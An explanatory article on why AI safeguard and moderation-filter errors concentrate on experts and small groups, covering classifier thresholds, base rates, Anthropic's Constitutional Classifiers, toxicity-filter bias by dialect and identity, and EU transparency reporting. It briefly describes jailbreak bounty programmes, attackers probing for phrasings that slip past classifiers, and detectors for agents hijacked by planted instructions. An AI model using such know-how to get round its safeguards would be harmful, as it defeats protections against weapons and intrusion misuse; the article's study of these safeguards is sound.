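# How AI safeguard errors concentrate on expert and heavy users

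## How a low average error rate can hide a near-certain one

Companies that run large AI models use safeguards, which are measures that stop or weaken a model's answer to a request judged dangerous, such as one for help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a computer network. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model, and others are separate programs that monitor the conversation. Both kinds also stop people who mean no harm, and companies usually report how often this happens as one average over all their traffic. Published averages range from a few hundredths of a per cent to a few per cent. The average can be this low even if a safeguard blocks almost every request that one group of users, such as biologists or security researchers, makes in their ordinary work.

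A low average error rate can hide a near-certain error for arithmetic reasons, most of which were known before chatbots. Computer-security researchers ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to find a handful of intruders in millions of log entries.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Current systems do much of their blocking with classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and decide whether to block them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many example requests and answers from these rules, and the team trained two classifiers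 on them. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as it appears, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. The system cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a fixed value, called the threshold.

A classifier can produce a false negative, which lets a harmful request through, or a false positive, which blocks a harmless one. Lowering its threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype for robustness and offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguard on nearly every question in a field. Some 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the team's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's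 chat site, which is far too much for a product.

The same threshold applies to everyone, but some people's requests score much closer to it than others'. Questions about recipes and spreadsheets score close to zero. A toxicologist's questions share vocabulary, and often substance, with the questions the classifier is meant to block, so their scores cluster around the threshold. A small change in the threshold therefore affects many of the toxicologist's questions and almost none of the questions about recipes or spreadsheets.

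### Three kinds of unwanted block

A block is a false positive only if the request was harmless, and the user and the company may disagree about whether it was.

A classifier mistake occurs when the classifier misreads and blocks a request that the company's own rules allow. For example, a student pastes in an exam question about reaction mechanisms, and the classifier gives it too high a score. Both the user and the company consider this an error, and better training can reduce such errors.

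A safety margin blocks requests that the company considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this practice in the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and attackers look for phrasings that get past them, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block even requests that it knows are "likely benign". A request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly then reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, and the dangerous ones stay blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that users would find it frustrating.

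Safeguards also block some dual-use work intentionally. Dual-use work is useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. When a user asks Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design at that level, the system passes the question to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. The classifier is working correctly in these cases, because Anthropic built it to catch this material.

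When a classifier blocks a dual-use request from a virologist at a vaccine company, the virologist will therefore see a legitimate request fail, while Anthropic's staff will see a correct detection. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope" content, and dual-use virology is in scope. Requests in the margin don't fit neatly into either view, because Anthropic blocks them on purpose and still counts them as false positives.

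A reported false-positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. On the same page, the company advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research, because a large fraction of dual-use biology queries triggers the fallback. Both statements can be true because intended blocks don't count as false positives. By the same logic, a company could lower its false-positive rate without letting any more requests through, by adding another topic to those it intends to block.

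The formulas below work under either standard, provided the same one applies to every group. The worked examples use the user's standard, under which a request is harmless if it serves legitimate work.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide the users into groups. Let *w* be a group's share of all harmless requests, and let *f* be its subgroup false-positive rate, the share of its own harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. The aggregate false-positive rate *F*, the share of all harmless requests from everyone together that the safeguard blocks, is then

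F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

with the weights adding up to 1. This is only counting. Out of N harmless requests, group 1 sends w₁N, and the safeguard blocks f₁w₁N of those. Adding up the groups and dividing by N gives F.

Now suppose specialists send 1% of the requests, and the safeguard blocks 90% of them. Everyone else sends the other 99%, and the safeguard blocks 0.1% of those.

F = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0090 + 0.00099 ≈ 0.01

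The average error rate is about 1%. Out of 100,000 harmless requests, the safeguard blocks 999, of which 900 come from specialists and 99 from everyone else. Specialists' requests make up 1% of the traffic but account for about 90% of the false positives. The safeguard blocks nine in ten of their harmless requests and one in a thousand of everyone else's, so a specialist's request is 900 times as likely to be blocked. The 1% average therefore doesn't match the rate for any user in the example, though readers may assume it applies to each of them.

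Smaller groups disappear more completely. If the specialists send one request in ten thousand, the average comes to 0.109%, against 0.1% in a world with no specialists at all. The average can also improve without helping anybody. If ordinary traffic doubles while the specialists in the first example send as much as before, F drops from 1% to about 0.55%, and nobody's chance of a block has changed. (All these rates are per request, so a person who sends thousands will run into even a low one.)

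Turned round, the formula gives a worst case. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so one group's term cannot exceed the total: wf ≤ F. Dividing by w gives

f ≤ F / w

with a cap at 100%, since no safeguard can block more than everything. A group sits exactly at the uncapped bound when the safeguard makes no errors on anyone else. With an average of 5%, a group that sends a tenth of the traffic can have a rate of up to 50%, and any group below 5% of the traffic can have a rate of 100%. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic put its own average at under 5%, counted in sessions. With an average of 0.05%, certain blocking is still possible for any group that sends fewer than one request in 2,000.

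The bound is the highest error rate a group could have given the average, and it isn't evidence that the group's actual rate is high. In the first example, F would be the same if specialists had a rate of zero and everyone else had a rate of 1.01%. Finding the actual rate requires measuring errors within the group.

### How Anthropic arrived at two averages

After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons, to guard the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly sampled 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paying (Pro) users and compared refusals with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic noted in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of that size.

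The well-known 0.38% is a difference that excludes refusals the model would have produced anyway. It counts conversations, and the sample was ordinary traffic that had not been sorted into harmless and harmful. The sample was also too small to show what happens to small groups. Users who account for one conversation in a thousand would contribute about five conversations to it. If the classifiers had blocked all five, the result would have risen by 0.1 points, and nobody could have told why from the total.

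The team also used averages to choose the classifiers' thresholds. It tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on false positives. The extra false positives could not exceed 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or 5% on OR-Bench, a test set for needless refusals, and the total could not exceed 5% on single-question WildChat conversations. Because each limit is an average over a whole dataset, nothing in the search protects a small group. Blocking every request from a group that makes up 0.2% of the longer WildChat conversations would use only 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points allowed there. If harmful requests resemble that group's requests, blocking them all would also catch the most jailbreaks per false positive.

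Sharma and colleagues did look inside one field, chemistry, and published what they found in an appendix.

| Requests | What the team counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals added by the classifiers | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models | False positives | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat | Blocks added to the model's own refusals | 3.4% |
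| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam designed to defeat web searches | False positives | 26.05% |

The false-positive rate on graduate-level questions is almost 70 times the rise on ordinary traffic. These are exam questions, harmless under Anthropic's own rules, so the blocks look like classifier mistakes. The team argues that the classifier understood too little chemistry to judge complex technical content. As evidence, they show that larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on these questions at equal robustness, which one would expect if the blocks were mistakes but not if they were deliberate policy.

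It is less clear how much this shows about chemists. People do not usually bring exam questions to Claude, and a working chemist's requests may be easier or harder than GPQA's. The WildChat figure is closer to real use, but it covers the general public asking about chemistry, including for homework. At a rate of 26%, questions like GPQA's could make up at most about 1.5% of traffic before they alone pushed the average past 0.38%. That would be a large share for graduate chemistry, so the low average is consistent with the high subgroup rate.

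The successor system has a lower average error rate, though it is measured differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a two-stage design. A probe, a detector that uses very little compute, reads the guarded model's internal activity during every exchange. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system blocks on a weighted combination of the two scores. In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system recorded what it would have blocked without blocking it. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

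That 0.05% is the share of all production queries that were refused, including dangerous ones. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post for general readers, presents it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. If harmful queries are rare, the two rates are nearly equal, and counting correct blocks as errors makes the safeguard look worse, if anything. The 87% is harder to defend because it compares a share of queries with an increase in refused conversations, for classifiers with different rules guarding different models. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and report its refusal rate on production traffic as 0.073%. The new system's 0.050% is about a third lower, and two intermediate designs in the same comparison had lower rates than both, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

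One finding in their paper illustrates the weighted sum with real classifiers. The team set a probe and two conventional classifiers to the same average refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. All three would have looked equally troublesome to users from the WildChat average alone.

### What a block reveals about the person

The false-positive rate starts from harmless requests and counts how many the safeguard blocks. A company that wants to act on a block, say by reviewing or closing an account, needs to go in the other direction: of the requests that the classifier flagged, how many really were harmful? That share is the precision. It depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful before any classifier has looked at them. With base rate *p*, detection rate *d* (the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches)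 and false-positive rate *f*, Bayes' rule gives

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among ten million requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 95 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 106 flagged requests is harmful.

If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a far higher number, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with this example and applies the same reasoning to security software. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which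 come from break-in attempts (two attempts, at about ten records each). If a detector catches all of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70%, 58% of its alarms are correct. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, even if the detector catches everything. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because it applies to far more records. Axelsson doubted that real systems could get down to 1 in 100,000 while still catching half or more of the intrusions, since a detector that catches more intrusions will also raise more false alarms.

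In Axelsson's scenario, a security officer has to deal with the false alarms and soon learns to ignore the alarms. Acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a rule for how long the officer should wait before acting. A chat safeguard usually blocks at once, without an officer reviewing the alarm, so false alarms burden the user and nobody at the company grows tired of them.

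For comparing groups it helps to write Bayes' rule in odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × d / f

The ratio d/f measures how much evidence a flag provides. For ordinary users in the worked example it is 0.95/0.001, or 950, so a flag is strong evidence, though most flags are still wrong because the base rate is so low. For the specialists it is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If their base rate is also 1 in 100,000, a flag raises the probability of harm only to about 1 in 95,000. The flag reflects the subject of the request, which is predictable from the person's job, and provides almost no evidence of intent. Pooling the two groups gives a precision of about 1 in 1,050, which is ten times too low for ordinary users and ninety times too high for specialists.

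It is fair to object that specialists may have a higher base rate of harmful requests, since their knowledge could let them do more harm and someone planning harm has good reason to pose as one. But even if their base rate were 100 times higher, at 1 in 1,000, a flag would raise the probability of harm only to 1 in 947, an increase of about 5%. A flagged request from a specialist would still be about one-ninth as likely to be harmful as a flagged request from anyone else.

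The conclusion does not depend on the particular base rate. *PreAct-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for monitoring language models, uses a figure of roughly 8% for the share of queries in real deployments that are malicious, a much wider class than requests for help with weapons. At that rate, almost 99% of the example classifier's flags on ordinary users would be correct, but a flag on a specialist would raise the probability of harm only from 8% to 8.4%.

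Measurements on AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers, show both effects. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in what they read. In eleven published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The researchers computed that at an attack rate of 2%, a detector scoring 0.879 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, had a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when they varied only the share of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Because the attacks and the detector stayed the same, that range implies a false-positive rate more than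 three times as high at one end as at the other. The *f* in Bayes' rule is a weighted sum over everyone who sends harmless traffic, so a precision measured on one population does not carry over to another with more experts in it.

To count the attack attempts in their bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues included only users with more than 5% of their queries refused, because the others might have joined for some other purpose. That filter is sensible among people invited to attack a system, but in ordinary traffic it would select every specialist in the worked example. Anthropic raised a milder idea in its 2025 post, which was to watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigate them more carefully. An investigator can look at things that the classifier cannot, so a flagged biologist could still be cleared. But repeated flags add little evidence when each one is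 weak. Ten in a row multiply a specialist's odds of harm by about 1.7, even if one treats the flags as independent, which overstates their combined weight.

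## Social media filters: errors by dialect, identity and language

Finding out which group bears a filter's errors requires measuring the groups separately. Researchers began doing this for text classifiers around 2017, with the filters that websites use to catch abusive comments. Those filters were small neural networks, much weaker than current language models, and their error rates are out of date. But auditors still use the methods, and in 2024 they found the same basic fault in commercial services, which is that filters block harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This is nearly always a classifier mistake, since hardly anyone who runs a comment section wants to block such sentences.

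### Words that count as evidence of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier trained at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company that builds moderation tools. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain identities. The classifier was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

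The word counts explain why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

share of comments with "gay" that are toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" had a 58% chance of being toxic, six times the average. The same calculation gives about 9% for "atheist", which is close to average. Training rewards a classifier for predicting the labels, and here a single word predicts them fairly well. The classifier could have learned to use the rest of the sentence, but it had few examples to learn from, because only an estimated 270 of the 127,820 comments used "gay" harmlessly.

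An ordinary test sample contains just as few of these comments, so testing on one barely reveals the fault. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the blanks with a wide range of identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term goes through the same templates, so any difference in false-positive rates between terms must come from the terms themselves.

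The team then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, which brought each term's share of toxic examples down to the average. They presumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. The total distance between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%, whereas adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead increased it slightly. The classifier's score on the ordinary test sample barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so neither the fault nor the repair was visible from that score alone.

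### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) looked at how a comment's author writes, rather than at what the comment is about, as Dixon and colleagues did. It studied African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use on social media. Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although the two sentences mean the same in the dialect and are equally harmless.

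The team trained its own classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. Twitter accounts don't usually state a user's race, so the researchers used an existing statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In the table, a false positive is a tweet that the classifier labelled offensive (or abusive, in the second set) but the annotators did not.

| Training set | Dialect | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
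|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| 24,783 tweets | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the first set, the classifier was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, yet its false-positive rate on African American English was five times as high. This is possible because accuracy counts offensive and harmless tweets together. The researchers who built that set searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, and annotators labelled 77% of the results offensive, with an even higher share for tweets in African American English. A classifier that labels almost everything in the dialect offensive will match the annotators' labels most of the time, and its errors will fall on the few harmless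 tweets.

The annotators' labels are doubtful too. Sap and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the extra context did correct real misreadings, the 46.3% error rate is too low by the standard of people who speak the dialect, because a tweet that annotators wrongly call offensive counts as a correct detection when the classifier agrees.

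Teams often collect training examples by searching for offensive words, so harmless uses of those words are scarce in the data. Annotators then judge each text without knowing who wrote it or for whom, and they label some of the harmless uses as abuse. Because the words predict the label in the training data, the classifier learns to raise the score wherever they appear. Posts by people who use the words every day therefore score near or above the threshold, much as a toxicologist's questions do with a weapons classifier. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found racial bias with all five.

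### Measuring a group without choosing a threshold

False-positive rates depend on the threshold, which each website can choose for itself. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure the scores themselves, so they started from the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless post scores lower than a randomly chosen abusive one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculated the AUC three times for each group, meaning the posts that mention a given identity, and changed where the posts came from each time.

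| Metric | Harmless posts | Abusive posts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | From the group | From the group | The classifier can't tell the group's harmless and abusive posts apart |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | From the group | From everyone else | The group's harmless posts score too high, which leads to false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | From everyone else | From the group | The group's abusive posts score too low, so the filter misses them |

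Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, of which 100 come from a small group, and blocks everything that scores above 0.5.

| Posts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, from everyone else | 9,000 | 0.1 |
| Abusive, from everyone else | 900 | 0.7 |
| Harmless, from the group | 20 | 0.2 |
| Harmless, from the group | 60 | 0.8 |
| Abusive, from the group | 20 | 0.95 |

The filter catches all the abuse but blocks 60 of the group's 80 harmless posts, or 75%. These are its only mistakes, so its overall figures still look excellent, with an accuracy of 99.4%, a false-positive rate of 0.66% (60 out of 9,080) and an AUC of 0.994. The BPSN AUC is 0.25, because only 20 of the group's 80 harmless posts score below the abusive posts from everyone else. The subgroup AUC is 1, because all 80 score below the group's own abusive posts.

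The last two numbers together can help identify a remedy. This classifier can distinguish abuse from harmless talk within the group, but it scores everything the group writes too high. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for everyone would allow the 60 blocked posts but also let 900 abusive ones through. Doing so only for the group would remove every error, provided the site knows which posts belong to the group. If the subgroup AUC were also low, no threshold would help, and the classifier would have to get better at distinguishing abuse from harmless talk on the subject.

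Perspective's first version had this problem. On the template sentences with the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than an abusive sentence without it. After Jigsaw trained a later version with the extra harmless examples, the BPSN AUC was 0.91. The improvement was smaller on real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million online comments and had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. The new version did better for most identities on short comments, which the repair had targeted, but its performance changed much less across comments of all lengths.

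These three scores replaced pinned AUC, an earlier score from Dixon and colleagues that mixes a group's posts with a general sample. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) showed that pinned AUC fails when groups differ in their share of abusive posts. They differ widely in the 1.8 million comments, where 28% of those that mention homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall.

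### Commercial filters in 2024

By the 2020s, companies were selling moderation as a service, after years in which these faults could have been corrected. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the faults remained. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The posts came from four public datasets, balanced so that half the posts about each group were hateful, which avoids the known weakness of pinned AUC.

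The largest gap was in Google's service. On ToxiGen, a dataset of partly machine-written statements about minorities, it flagged 39.1% of harmless statements overall but as many as 99% of those about one group. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only 200 of which were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

The averages also changed with the test material. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless posts on ToxiGen and 42.3% on HateXplain, whose posts are short and more explicit. But it also missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, which seldom use slurs. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless posts on ToxiGen and 41.1% on HateXplain, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a low or a high error rate depending on the dataset.

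Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity words within otherwise identical sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 over the word for the majority group. But the bias did not affect all minorities, and words for Latin Americans mostly scored lower than "white". The identity words did not always cause the bias either. Google's service had flagged many harmless posts about Muslims, but swapping the words for Muslims changed its scores little, which the researchers could not fully explain.

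Two of the researchers sorted 928 of the services' false positives by hand. Many were plain descriptions, or neutral sentences that named a group. Others were reclaimed slurs, or replies that repeated hateful language to argue against it. They judged that some of the posts really were hateful, from 2% of Microsoft's supposed false positives to 13% of Perspective's, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. A measured false-positive rate therefore depends partly on who does the labelling, even when the labellers are specialists with time to think.

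### The duty to report errors in the European Union

Outsiders can audit a service that accepts their queries, but for the filters inside the big social networks they mostly depend on what the companies publish. The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, sets a minimum for these disclosures. Article 15(1)(e), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these figures down by official language.

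The second article therefore requires the largest platforms to report errors for each of the EU's 24 official languages. These groups are broad, because a single figure for English covers every dialect.

At first each company used its own format for transparency reports. The European Commission set common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), and the first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined those of the eight largest social networks. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study is inconsistent about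 LinkedIn, listing it once under languages and once under countries.

The overall figures look good at first sight. Besides accuracy and precision they include recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught. If a platform's three figures all describe the same sample, they also reveal what share *p* of that sample broke the rules. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful flag, so

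1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table solves this for *p*.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
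| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (over 100%) |

YouTube's system caught only 0.15% of violations but was 98.9% accurate, and a system that never flagged anything would have been equally accurate. To produce TikTok's figures, a sample would have to consist almost entirely of rule-breaking posts, which suggests that TikTok tested its system on posts that somebody already suspected. The system would have wrongly flagged more than half of the few harmless posts in such a sample. No single sample can produce Snapchat's three figures, so Snapchat must have calculated them on different data or averaged them differently. The platforms evidently measured different things, so comparing their accuracies is of little use in judging whose filter is better.

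In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly calls the accuracy figures published under the Act "essentially meaningless". Davy also explains why successful appeals are a poor substitute for precision. Many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes never appeal, and some groups appeal less than others, so a group that has given up appealing would look the same as a group with no complaints.

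Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That total includes harmless posts, such as holiday photos, that no filter would remove. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, an aggregator's summary of the figures for that quarter, reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. It also counts at least 52 million wrongful removals across the two sites. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, but Meta describes its mistake rate as otherwise consistent.

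Averages over all kinds of violation also hide differences. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 19.3 million automated removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Spam made up 56% of them, and hateful conduct 2.3%. Facebook's published average precision of 0.96 means that about 4% of automated removals were mistakes. If the mix was similar in the following half-year, those mistakes could, in the worst case, include every automated removal for hateful conduct.

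The independent audits that the Act requires under Article 37 might help. Zornetta (2026) regards them as one of the Act's most significant innovations, and notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. Trujillo and colleagues found a large discrepancy that such audits could examine, between two numbers that should match. YouTube reported 29.95 million removals and other measures that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service (not counting ads), but submitted only 0.17 million of them to the EU's public database.

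### Small groups and endless groups

A random sample of 10,000 conversations, twice the size of Anthropic's, contains only about ten from a group that accounts for 0.1% of traffic. If the safeguard blocked none of those ten, the group's true block rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten conversations in a row would get through about 5% of the time. With 1,000 conversations from the group, the margin of error shrinks to about three percentage points, but a random sample would need a million conversations to include that many.

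Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the traffic into groups and drawing a fixed number from each. An evaluator could label 1,000 conversations from the small group and 1,000 from everyone else, and get a usable rate for both. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of traffic gives the aggregate. The method requires a way to find the group before the sample is labelled. Borkan and colleagues selected some of their 450,000 comments by using models from earlier rounds of labelling to find those that probably mentioned an identity. Such models tend to find the obvious cases, so the estimate may not hold for members of the group who write differently.

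It is also unclear which groups to measure. Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied classifiers that are fair to each listed group as a whole but unfair to some people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a filter checks equal numbers of harmless posts in English and Polish, and half the posts in each language are about religion and half about sexuality. It blocks 20% of the English posts about sexuality, 20% of the Polish posts about religion, and nothing else. The filter then blocks 10% of the posts in each language and 10% of the posts on each topic, so separate audits by language and by topic would find no difference.

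Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which may also be left out, produce 59,049 possible groups, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning. To check for false positives, the auditor keeps only the harmless posts and looks for a rule that predicts, at least slightly better than chance, which of them the filter blocked. Such a rule describes a mistreated group. No known method finds one efficiently in the worst case, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that standard machine-learning techniques work in practice.

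Even this search can miss a very small group. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap in a group's error rate by the group's size, partly because nobody can measure tiny groups reliably. If a group sends 0.1% of the harmless requests and its error rate is 90 percentage points above the average, the product is only 0.0009. An audit that tolerates a product of up to 0.005 would pass the filter. To protect such a group, auditors have to name it in advance and sample it deliberately.

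### When nobody records the group

Few services record their users' professions, so an evaluator usually has to rely on the topic of the request, for example by counting questions about viruses as questions from virologists. Dixon and colleagues similarly grouped comments by the words in them, because they had no information about the commenters.

Sap and colleagues tested how much using estimated dialect as a substitute for race distorts the result. Their first classifier labeled tweets in estimated African American English offensive 2.1 times as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Among 5.4 million tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive as tweets by white users. The gap was smaller because not all African Americans use the dialect, and those who do don't use it in every tweet.

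A topic's error rate can understate or overstate how often a safeguard blocks experts' harmless requests. If students and professionals each ask half of all harmless virology questions, and a safeguard blocks 30% of the students' questions and 90% of the professionals', the topic's error rate is 60%, well below the rate for professionals. But if only a third of a professional virologist's requests concern virology and the rest go through, the safeguard blocks 30% of that person's requests, half the topic's rate. A company could find out which figure describes its users by asking a sample of them their occupation, as the survey did with race.

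## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that the model's safeguards, taken together, trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions", where a session is one continuous conversation or agent run. Both statements can be true if few sessions touch on biology. Two months later Anthropic retrained the classifier and explained what it had changed, so we can compare which users were blocked before and after.

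### A launch with biology blocked

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to a small group of organisations. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

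Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on so narrow a block because it worried that well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

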